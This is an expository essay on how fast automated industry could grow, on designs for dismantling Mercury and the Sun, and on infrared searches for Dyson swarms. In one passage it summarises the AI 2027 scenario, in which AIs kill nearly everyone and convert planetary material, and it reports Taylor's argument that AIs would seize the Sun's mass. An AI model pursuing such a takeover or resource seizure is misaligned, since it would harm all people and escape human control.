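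Averaged over day and night, a sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre. The panel turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, the panel takes a little over a day to generate the 4.1 million joules used to make it. Cables, converters, iron batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the energy payback time of the whole system to 10.4 days.

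The factories that make the grid also take energy to build, and fast growth makes this cost heavier because each factory has had less time to earn it back. Binder's figures put the full payback time at 10.4 + 154λ days, where λ is the growth rate per day. Growth can be no faster than one divided by the payback time, so the limit satisfies

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of λ = 0.054 a day, which means the industry doubles every 13 days. Including the time spent processing materials and building factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across all four versions of the design, some without batteries or long power lines, it stays between about ten days and a month, even if each step in the supply chain adds as much as 12 days of transport and waiting.

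This is the best argument so far that ordinary materials could support doubling within weeks, but it covers only the grid. Without new technology elsewhere, even free energy would raise the growth rate of Binder's whole economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five or six months. Doubling within weeks would require redesigning every other essential industry as radically as he redesigned solar power. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to be a serious obstacle, but leaves open whether robots, vehicles and computer chips would be, because their supply chains are much longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

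Chips are the most obvious potential bottleneck, because the most advanced ones need factories that take years to build and equipment that very few companies can make. Binder doubts that chips would delay growth, since they make up a small share of the equipment and older chips would work for many purposes. But even if chips are a small share of the cost, they can still limit the speed of growth if nothing works without them and each new chip factory is finished late.

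Some minerals would also run short. At 100 terawatts, roughly five times present world energy use, the grid would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. If it doubled every fortnight from today's level, it would reach 100 terawatts in about five weeks. At 1,000 terawatts it would need twice the known reserves of tin. Iodine can be extracted from seawater, and other designs might avoid caesium, but each alternative takes some research. Panels on all the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only eight or nine doublings above present use.

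### If the doublings speed up

Products usually get cheaper to make as an industry grows. Forethought collected estimates of how many times an industry's output must double before its costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast.

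Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate itself doubles after every three doublings. Then three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

Unless something sets a minimum doubling time, all further growth, however large, fits into six years. The table shows how much a minimum would lengthen the 28 doublings needed to get from the mass of everything people have built to the mass of Mercury.

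| Shortest possible doubling time | Time for 28 doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 6 years |
| Two weeks | 6.3 years |
| One month | 7 years |
| Six months | 15.5 years |
| One year (no speed-up) | 28 years |

The six-year total would fall to two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling of industry, and rise to ten if it doubled only after every five. These totals assume that the trend continues for far longer than anyone has observed, and the essential industry with the least room for improvement would hold back the rest. If the energy needed for production halved only once every ten doublings, the total would be 20 years.

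Forethought uses biology to estimate the minimum doubling time for automated industry. Fruit fly populations can double in days in good conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and can behave in complicated ways, so Davidson and Hadshar consider days or weeks a reasonable lower limit for self-replicating machines. Small size helps because many processes run faster at a small scale, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions.

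The comparison with rats is weaker than it looks, because rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an automated industry would have to make its own equivalent from ore, air and sunlight. Algae come closer to doing this, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity for anything else or send energy a thousand kilometres. Binder's grid is better evidence about machines people could use, and it also gives a doubling time of weeks.

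### Weak links

Every estimate so far assumes that machines can do all the jobs a growing industry needs. Many economists think the last few jobs to be automated will hold back the rest for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a large set of essential tasks, which they call weak links. For example, a car factory that can make unlimited engines but seats for only a thousand cars can finish only a thousand cars.

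One study calculated that at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth in American business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Most of the growth therefore came from handing new tasks to machines rather than from better machines in old tasks.

The figure of 87 per cent is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge when each became automated. It drops to 57 per cent if tasks substitute for one another even less easily than Jones and Tonetti assume, and they report no figure for automation at half the speed ChatGPT estimated. The general point that partial automation gives limited gains doesn't depend on the exact number.

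Their model gives the size of those gains. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. It is 0 if they can't substitute at all, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Work that people do at a computer makes up about a third of the economy, so infinitely good AI at every desk would raise output by less than 20 per cent. Infinite productivity in 95 per cent of all tasks would multiply output by only 3.6.

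With the same 95 per cent of tasks automated, Binder concludes that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The answers differ because Jones and Tonetti assume everybody stays in their old job, whereas Binder moves people from the automated tasks to the 5 per cent of tasks that still need them. If workers start out spread evenly, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many. In Jones and Tonetti's model, moving the workers would raise the gain from 3.6-fold to about 70-fold. Binder is right that people would move, though many would need retraining.

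A 70-fold increase is only about six doublings, far short of the 28 needed for Mercury. If machines could not do one task in 20, there could still be an enormous economic boom, but growth would stop long before industry reached the size of a planet. Binder expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by the time they matter, and the range of tasks needed is narrower than it first appears. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will go on caring for patients with dementia, running kindergartens and playing professional sport, but none of those is a step in making a robot. Rewiring a renovated building, which is also on their list, is much closer to the work that machines would have to master.

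Growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations is far slower than in Binder's. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A model that produces infinite income no longer describes a real economy, but Jones and Tonetti's equations do also produce an explosion once the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must go before growth speeds up.

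Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to this disagreement. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner.

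Some forecasts are more modest still. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. Added to growth of 2 per cent a year, these would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 33 or 26. Binder objects that estimates like Acemoglu's assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. AI has already gone far beyond those abilities, so such forecasts are of little use for predicting how an economy run by machines would grow.

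### Growth modes

A third approach is based on long-run history instead of factories or tasks. Robin Hanson has argued that the human economy has passed through three growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time: roughly 250,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for industrial societies. The move to farming made growth over 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

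Hanson's approach has the advantage that, unlike most economic models, it does not assume the future will resemble the industrial era. But its evidence is thin. Two transitions are too few to establish a pattern, nobody measured output in the Stone Age, and the pattern gives no reason why a third jump should be as large as the others. Hanson's answer is close to Binder's doubling time for his solar grid, but the two calculations have nothing in common, and the agreement could easily be chance.

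### Two separate disagreements

| Estimate | Are machines able to do every necessary job? | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | No | 33 years; 26 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | Not by 2075 | 28 years in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, everything improves like computers | Not by 2040 | about 7 years in 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes sooner | under 3 years by 2040 |
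| Forethought | Yes | about 1 year at first |
| Binder, 2017 methods | Yes | 9 to 14 months |
| Binder, best existing methods | Yes | 4 to 8 months |
| Hanson, another jump like the last two | Not specified | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Binder's solar grid alone | Yes | 10 days to a month |
| Rats; fruit flies | Not applicable | 6 weeks; days |

Binder and the economists disagree mostly about whether and when machines will do every necessary job. *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise describes forecasts of slow growth as forecasts that full automation won't happen. The estimates also measure different things. Economists usually forecast the value of everything people buy, including haircuts and nursing, while Binder counts physical output. A country could double its machinery every year without haircuts getting any faster.

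People who assume full automation disagree about the engineering. Present-day methods support a doubling time of roughly a year, and nobody has found a material shortage or construction delay that would stretch it to decades. Arguments for a doubling time of weeks depend on redesigned robots, chips and factories, which nobody has yet analysed as carefully as the solar grid. Reaching the mass of Mercury would take 28 doublings, which is about 33 years at 14 months per doubling, or 13 months at two weeks per doubling.

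### From growth rates to dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, gives dates for this kind of growth. It describes AI systems surpassing people at every task during 2027, then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. In the race ending, the United States and China give their AIs special economic zones to fill with robots and factories. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AIs then kill nearly everyone, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun.

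Trillions of tonnes is a few times the mass of everything people have made. Suppose the robot industry began in 2028 with a thousandth of that human-made mass and had put three trillion tonnes into orbit around the Sun seven years later. It would have to double at least 11 times, or about once every seven months. That is faster than Binder's estimate for 2017 methods but within his range for the best existing ones, so the build-up wouldn't require nanotechnology. Launching that much material from Earth on chemical rockets in five years would release about eight times the heat an industry could release while keeping direct warming under a degree. To stay under that limit, much of the material would have to come from elsewhere or travel by other means. The satellites would still have only about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass.

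When the loop starts affects the dates far more than it affects the doubling times. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the leap during 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they described. In November 2025 they added a note that they don't know exactly when AI will match people in all areas. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were already somewhat later. They now publish revised forecasts separately. If the robot economy started five years later, the satellites would move to 2040, but the doubling time would still be seven months.

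## Designs for taking apart planets and the Sun

Designs for using entire planets are decades older than *AI 2027*, and most of them derive from a one-page paper about how to search for aliens.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how astronomers might find a civilisation that sent no signals. Industry develops far faster than stars age, so he expected any civilisation they found to be millions of years old. He expected that by then it would have grown to the limits of its matter and energy, much as Thomas Malthus had expected human populations to grow to the limits of their food.

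Dyson used our solar system as his example, with Jupiter as the supply of matter. Industry that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years. He estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need 10^37 joules, or about 800 years of the Sun's output. This is nearly five times Jupiter's binding energy, so the estimate leaves room for waste. Spread over a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would be 2 to 3 metres thick, enough for a comfortable habitat and the machinery to use the sunlight falling on the shell's inner side. He concluded that we should expect an intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of starting to industrialise.

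Dyson's growth rate was cautious, since world energy use has grown by about 2.4 per cent a year over the past 75 years. The weak point is the assumption that growth continues for 3,000 years, which he justified only by Malthusian pressure. He said that he was not predicting humanity's future, and in 2008 he called the idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

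Dyson meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on separate orbits, as Richard Carrigan's *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) explains, though many readers imagined a solid shell. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star and catching much of its light. It needs little strength because each collector is in free fall, whereas a solid shell would need a material far stronger than any known. Carrigan thought that building a swarm from a Jupiter's mass of material would probably take much longer than a thousand years, and pointed out that the Great Wall of China took 2,500 years and weighs only about a billion tonnes. But the wall's builders had no machines that could build more machines, so their pace is poor evidence of how fast an industry with such machines could build.

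Dyson also suggested a way to take a planet apart, which Freitas describes in *Xenology* (1979). Machines would lay conducting cables along the planet's lines of latitude and run a current through them to create a magnetic field. Generators in orbit would push against this field, giving up some of their motion to make the planet spin faster. Once the Earth turned about once every 100 minutes, rock at the equator would be ready to fly off, and further spinning would gradually strip away the rest. At the 100-minute rate, the Earth's rotation would hold about 4 × 10^31 joules, a fifth of its binding energy. Freitas gives a figure ten times lower, which doesn't fit the planet's mass and size. The method has the advantage of delivering much of the energy as motion instead of heat. In an interview for Web of Stories, Dyson credited the idea to the novelist Olaf Stapledon and said he wasn't advocating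 it.

### Self-copying factories and nested shells

Dyson's paper gives a growth rate but no design for the machines that would achieve it. In 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment, mine the soil, run on sunlight and build a copy of itself in about a year. Bradbury complained in 1999 that people had since forgotten the study. He had asked Robert Freitas, one of its authors, what molecular machines would add to the design, and Freitas replied that "the parts count is lower". A molecular factory might need only 10 to 15 kinds of part, because its parts are chemical elements.

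Bradbury wanted to use planets as material for computers. His Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a series of computronium shells around a star, each inside the next. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell farther out runs on the heat given off by the one inside it. Bradbury's post *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) estimates that the shells together could use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 per cent for a single shell. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he proposed making each shell from materials suited to its temperature, possibly titanium carbide or sapphire for shells near the star.

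The outer shells need the most material. Each shell has to pass on the star's full power, and a shell at half the temperature needs 16 times the area. A shell at 300 K would be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At 1 kilogram per square metre, the figure Bradbury used for collectors and radiators, its mass would be two and a half times Mercury's. A shell at 30 K would be about 170 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and, at the same mass per square metre, would weigh three times as much as all the planets combined.

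The colder shell could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy, so a civilisation might still want it. Bradbury called radiator mass the "killer" for his design. A civilisation could catch the Sun's light without dismantling Jupiter, but computing with that light as efficiently as possible would take more material than the planets contain.

### Mercury in 31 years

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known timetable for dismantling a planet, drawing on an unpublished analysis by Bradbury. The calculation is in the preprint, and the published article omits most of it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task and copy anything nature does, including self-replication.

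They chose Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70 per cent metal. Half its mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They make five assumptions about the work:

- It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to the planet as usable energy.
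- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit around the Sun takes five years.
- Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of solar collectors receives 9 billion watts. It supplies 3 billion watts of usable power and uses 300 million of those to lift rock off the planet. That lifts 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years, and half of that rock makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that repeating this cycle would dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

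The five-year wait limits how fast the number of collectors can grow. In under three days, a working collector lifts enough rock to replace itself, but the replacement doesn't start work for another five years. With that delay, the formula for delayed growth, λ = r × e^(−λτ), gives a doubling time of eight and a half months. Calculating the whole schedule from the stated assumptions gives about 35 years, slightly longer than the preprint's figure. The table shows the effect of a shorter wait.

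| Time to turn rock into working collectors | Eventual doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury, ignoring heat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8½ months | 35 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months |
| No wait | 2 days | 15 weeks |

A doubling time of eight and a half months is close to Binder's estimates for an automated economy using existing methods, so the growth rate isn't extreme. But the calculation covers only collectors. Mines, launchers and factories would have to multiply just as fast, and the preprint doesn't calculate their mass or build time. Sandberg has since said that his main difficulty is deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment.

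### The planet gets too hot

Lifting nearly all of Mercury in four years takes an average of 1.4 × 10^22 watts, or about 2 × 10^8 watts for every square metre of the planet's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that processing and losses take nine times as much. If all of this additional power became heat on the planet, the surface would reach about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, and the mines and launchers would vaporise.

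Armstrong and Sandberg describe a present-day version of the project in which a factory in orbit does the processing, which could keep some of the heat off the ground. But even if everything except launching happened in space, and the launchers lost only 1 per cent of the lifting energy, the ground would reach about 2,400 K, which is above iron's melting point of 1,811 K.

The preprint raises the question of how to cool Mercury's core but doesn't calculate the surface temperature. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by thequantummilkman, calculates that the Sun's full output would heat Mercury to 97,000 K if all of it ended up there. Assuming that disassembly releases as much heat as the energy it uses to lift material, thequantummilkman concludes that overheating would begin about two decades into the project and prolong it by decades to millennia.

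Other critics argue that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because mirrors can't make a target brighter than the surface of the Sun. They are right about mirrors, which could deliver at most 5 × 10^21 watts to Mercury, a third of what the lifting alone needs. But Sandberg replies that the plan relies on turning sunlight into electricity or microwaves. This conversion gives off waste heat at the collectors, and the remaining energy can power something hotter than the Sun, just as solar panels can power a welding arc.

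The next table shows how long it would take to dismantle Mercury if the machines kept its surface at a fixed temperature. The times account for the planet's radiating area shrinking as the work goes on.

| Surface temperature | Heat on the planet is 9 times the lifting energy | Heat equals the lifting energy | Heat is 1% of the lifting energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 200,000 years | 22,000 years | 220 years |
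| 2,000 K | 12,500 years | 1,400 years | 14 years |
| 4,000 K | 780 years | 87 years | 10 months |

The bottom row is barely possible even in principle, since the most heat-resistant materials known melt at around 4,000 K. At 2,000 K, the machines would be floating on molten rock and metal. A surface at 1,000 K is more realistic, and 220 years would then be enough if nearly all the processing took place in space.

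That figure also requires the equipment on the ground to waste almost no power. Bradbury expected the receivers to convert 70 to perhaps 90 per cent of the beamed power into electricity. At 90 per cent, the schedule at 1,000 K grows to about 2,500 years. For a method that launches all of Mercury from its surface, a few centuries to a few thousand years is therefore a better estimate than 31 years. That is still very short compared with the planet's age of 4.5 billion years.

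### Ways around the heat

When Leitl called surface heating "a very stringent constraint" in 1999, Bradbury suggested putting the heat first into the planet, then into the departing material, and finally into radiators. At the average power used in the last four years of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the planet would warm by 1,500 degrees in about three weeks, even if the heat spread evenly through it. But rock conducts so slowly that most of the heat would stay near the surface.

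Bradbury proposed growing tall stalks of diamond-like material from the ground and pumping coolant up them to radiators in space. Radiating the same average power at 1,000 K would require a sphere of radiators about 430,000 kilometres in radius, slightly more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Nobody has designed a structure that large that could hold itself up above Mercury as the planet shrank.

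Bradbury's last resort was to boil the planet and let the vapour condense on thin surfaces far away, with different elements collecting at different temperatures. This uses the heat, and a larger surface can radiate more of it. Leitl asked how anyone would catch the vapour. thequantummilkman adds that there would be enough power to drive large numbers of iron atoms off the planet only once the swarm was well advanced.

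A gentler suggestion from thequantummilkman is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and catch it with heavy satellites on low passes. The collisions would heat the satellites, which could then cool in space. By a rough estimate, about half the energy would go into useful motion, but nobody has worked out how large the satellites must be to survive the impacts or how often they could return.

The same critic considers spinning Mercury apart with the pressure of sunlight. Even with the Sun's whole output, it would take about 11 years for the equator to reach escape speed. The planet would have to reflect nearly all the light, because absorbing even 1 per cent would heat its surface to about 31,000 K.

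### Catching the light without the planet

The easiest way to avoid the heat is to use less material. Sandberg now prefers a swarm of very light foil to the heavier collectors in the preprint, and says it could be built from only the biggest asteroids, without mining Mercury. He accepts that waste heat could slow concentrated mining, and sees this as another reason to spread the work across the asteroid belt.

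Foil weighing about 0.8 grams per square metre is so light that the pressure of sunlight can balance the Sun's gravity. A complete sphere of it at Mercury's distance would weigh 3 × 10^19 kilograms, a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass and about a thirtieth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Equipment to turn the light into useful power would increase the mass, perhaps by a large factor.

Even if the foil came from Mercury, heat would be much less of a problem. If all the rock lifted were usable and the machines released nine times the lifting energy as heat on the ground, they could launch enough for the sphere in about 20 years with the surface at 1,000 K, compared with 200,000 years for the whole planet.

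Small bodies can also shed their binding energy faster. At equal density, the time needed to radiate away a given fraction of it is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a body a hundredth as wide as Mercury could do so a million times faster. The heat from processing the material falls less steeply with size because it depends on the amount of material. However, sunlight at Ceres is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so Bradbury expected asteroids to take longer, whereas Leitl thought them "fundamentally much easier".

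Capturing most of the Sun's energy could therefore take decades or less, even if dismantling Mercury takes thousands of years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, capturing that energy requires dismantling the whole planet only because their collectors are so thick.

### Dismantling the Sun

The Sun contains more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass. In 2025, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor predicted that machines would probably repurpose at least half of the Sun's mass within 10,000 years, and considered that estimate conservative. Taylor's argument starts from the theoretical limit on a computer's speed, which is proportional to the computer's energy. Nearly all of that energy is in the computer's mass, and the Sun is by far the largest store of mass within four light-years. Taylor argued that competing AIs would want this mass to keep up with one another, while a single AI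 in control could take it knowing that the machines could later be turned into something else.

Taking apart the Sun would be physically much harder than taking apart any planet. If the Sun had uniform density, doing so in 10,000 years would need an average of 7 × 10^29 watts, about 1,900 times its present output. Its dense core more than doubles the energy needed, but the heat already in the gas supplies about half of the total, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

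Fusing one part in 5,000 of the Sun's mass, or about a fifth of Jupiter's mass, would release enough energy to lift the rest. The machines would first have to lift some hydrogen and fuse it in reactors outside the Sun, because the Sun's core releases energy far too slowly.

Getting rid of the heat is harder. If the reactors and lifting machines released as much energy in heat as they used for lifting, radiators at 1,000 K would have to cover a sphere reaching well beyond Jupiter's orbit. If the heat were only 1 per cent of the lifting energy, the sphere would fit just inside the orbit of Venus, but the Earth would receive about 20 times as much heat as it does now, and its surface temperature would rise above 250 °C unless something shielded it. With the same 1 per cent loss, spreading the work over 200,000 years would reduce the waste heat to about the Sun's present output.

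Early proposals for dismantling stars tried to avoid the slow work of lifting material off them. Freitas describes a gamma-ray laser, based on an idea of the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, that might make a star explode so that robot ships could collect the debris. The beam would deliver about 10^7 watts per square metre to a spot 10 kilometres wide. The Sun's surface already emits six times as much, so there is little reason to expect an explosion. In *Set the controls for the heart of the Sun*, a half-joking 1997 post to the Extropians, CarlF proposed a fusion bomb the size of Uranus. He was right that the Sun contains more than enough fuel to blow itself apart, but he admitted that part of his calculation was a wild guess.

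One of Taylor's readers suggested using strong magnetic fields to draw gas off the Sun's surface, cooling most of it for storage and firing some back to balance the forces. This is more plausible because the machines could work steadily and stay outside the Sun. Another reader, who expected the work to take longer than 10,000 years, thought logistics and waste heat would be the obstacle rather than inventing the technology. Others complained that the essay hardly argued for its central claim that AI could consume the Sun vastly faster than the Sun consumes itself.

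Another reason to leave the Sun until last is that it yields little building material for the energy required. Lifting a Jupiter's mass of gas from the Sun's surface takes about 180 times as much energy as dismantling Jupiter, and nearly all of that gas would be hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. The Sun's heavier elements have roughly ten times the combined mass of all the planets, but they are thinly mixed through the hydrogen and helium.

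Taylor's readers had a moral argument about what counts as waste. Some held that letting the Sun shine is the irreversible choice, because it permanently uses up hydrogen that could be stored for later. They suggested lighting the Earth artificially, which would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output. One reader estimated that even a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies permanently out of reach.

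Their opponents replied that many people would want to keep living on Earth under the real Sun, and that no system with much respect for their wishes would dismantle it. One doubted that it made sense to speak of "losing" galaxies that nobody could reach for billions of years. Another pointed out that a civilisation could build an enormous industry from 0.1 per cent of the Sun, or at another star, without changing anything on Earth. That fraction of the Sun has about the same mass as Jupiter. This would be enough for a civilisation that wanted to send out probes quickly, but not for one that wanted as much computing as possible.

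### Six hours of sunlight

The title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper refers to a different project, which begins once the swarm around the Sun is complete. They calculate how long the swarm would need, using all its power, to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a self-copying machine that would build more probes on arrival. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree. The rest of the probe is mostly fuel for slowing down.

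| Method of slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy, as time at full swarm power | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
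| None; the expansion of the universe slows the probe | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six-hour figure covers only the energy needed to launch the probes and, for antimatter rockets, to make the fuel. It leaves out the decades or centuries needed to build the swarm and the time needed to make the probes and launchers. Launching 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours would require about 70,000 launches a second. Even a launcher as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to push each probe with a force about 40,000 times its weight on Earth.

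Armstrong and Sandberg plan to use fixed launchers because a rocket that had to speed itself up as well as slow down would need vastly more fuel. *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg's paper identifies as its two most vulnerable assumptions. At the speeds they plan for, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram can destroy a probe. If large dust particles were ten times as common as assumed, unshielded probes would struggle to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

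The launch also would not reorganise anything outside the solar system until the probes arrived. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, the first probes would take about 3 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and others would take billions of years to reach the most distant targets.

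## What the sky shows

Other civilisations could have had a head start of billions of years. If civilisations often arise and quickly reorganise their surroundings, some stars and perhaps whole galaxies should already have swarms of energy collectors around them. Dyson proposed searching for them in a 1960 paper.

Collectors have to radiate the energy they catch as waste heat. An object at T kelvins shines most strongly at about 2,900/T micrometres. The Sun's surface, at 5,800 K, is brightest at half a micrometre, in visible light, while a swarm at 300 K is brightest at about 10 micrometres, in the infrared. A swarm that catches a tenth of a star's light therefore dims the star by a tenth and radiates the same amount of power in the infrared.

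Ordinary stars give off very little light at these wavelengths, so even a thin swarm would stand out. If collectors at 300 K absorbed 1 per cent of the light of a star like the Sun, they would be about six times as bright as the star at 12 micrometres.

Dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared, and distinguishing it from waste heat is the main difficulty in every search so far. It surrounds young stars, fills galaxies where stars are forming, and glows around the black holes at the centres of many galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), which sets out the method for the G-HAT survey, discusses how to tell dust and waste heat apart.

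### Swarms around stars

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reviews the early searches. Richard Carrigan examined about 11,000 sources recorded by IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983, and found only a few weak candidates, most of which looked like dusty stars. Jugaku and Nishimura checked 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years and found no nearly complete swarms.

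A much larger search, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), combined data from WISE, an infrared satellite about a thousand times as sensitive as IRAS, with two other catalogues. It covered about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. Seven of these stars, all red dwarfs, emitted more infrared than the team could explain. In the best-fitting swarm models, the swarms were at 100 to 275 K and caught 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light.

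In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars more closely and added three weaker candidates. The stars' masses, sizes and compositions were normal for red dwarfs. The team's spectra showed no signs of youth, which made a disc of dust left over from planet formation less likely.

In at least three cases, the excess infrared turned out to have a more ordinary source. At the relevant wavelengths, WISE blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a red dwarf and a distant dusty galaxy behind it can look like one object. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each. A swarm warm enough to match the data would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide at that distance,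 too small for the telescope to see as a separate object.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, looked for similar galaxies in older images and radio surveys. The table combines their results with the telescope observations.

| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | The Webb telescope shows one about an arcsecond away |
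| G | Radio telescopes show one about five arcseconds away |
| B, C | Strong evidence in archives |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source lies almost exactly behind the star |
| F, H, J | Ambiguous |
| I | No clear sign |

The last row may not mean much, because Candidate D also looked clean in the archives and its galaxy appeared only in the Webb images.

Suazo and colleagues considered this kind of coincidence but underestimated how often it happens. By their figures, about 1.2 stars in 100,000 have a suitable galaxy almost directly behind them. They applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. This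 is an overestimate, because other checks would have rejected most of those galaxies, but seven is no longer surprising. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that background galaxies explain all seven original candidates.

If so, the search found nothing, which limits how common swarms could be. If a fraction f of stars have a detectable swarm, the chance of finding none among N stars is (1 − f)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/N. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the limit at 6.7 stars in ten million. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this would still allow about 67,000 swarms.

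### Galaxies full of swarms

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by their energy use. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of a star, and a Type III most of the output of a galaxy. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a galaxy should not stay half-settled for long, because even settlers moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross it in about 100 million years, far less than its age. Most galaxies should therefore be either unsettled or fully settled, and the settled ones should be bright in the infrared.

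Griffith and colleagues searched the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appeared as more than points of light in WISE images. None turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared. Fifty emitted enough infrared to be consistent with converting more than half their starlight, but these include well-known natural objects such as Arp 220, a dusty galaxy with intense star formation.

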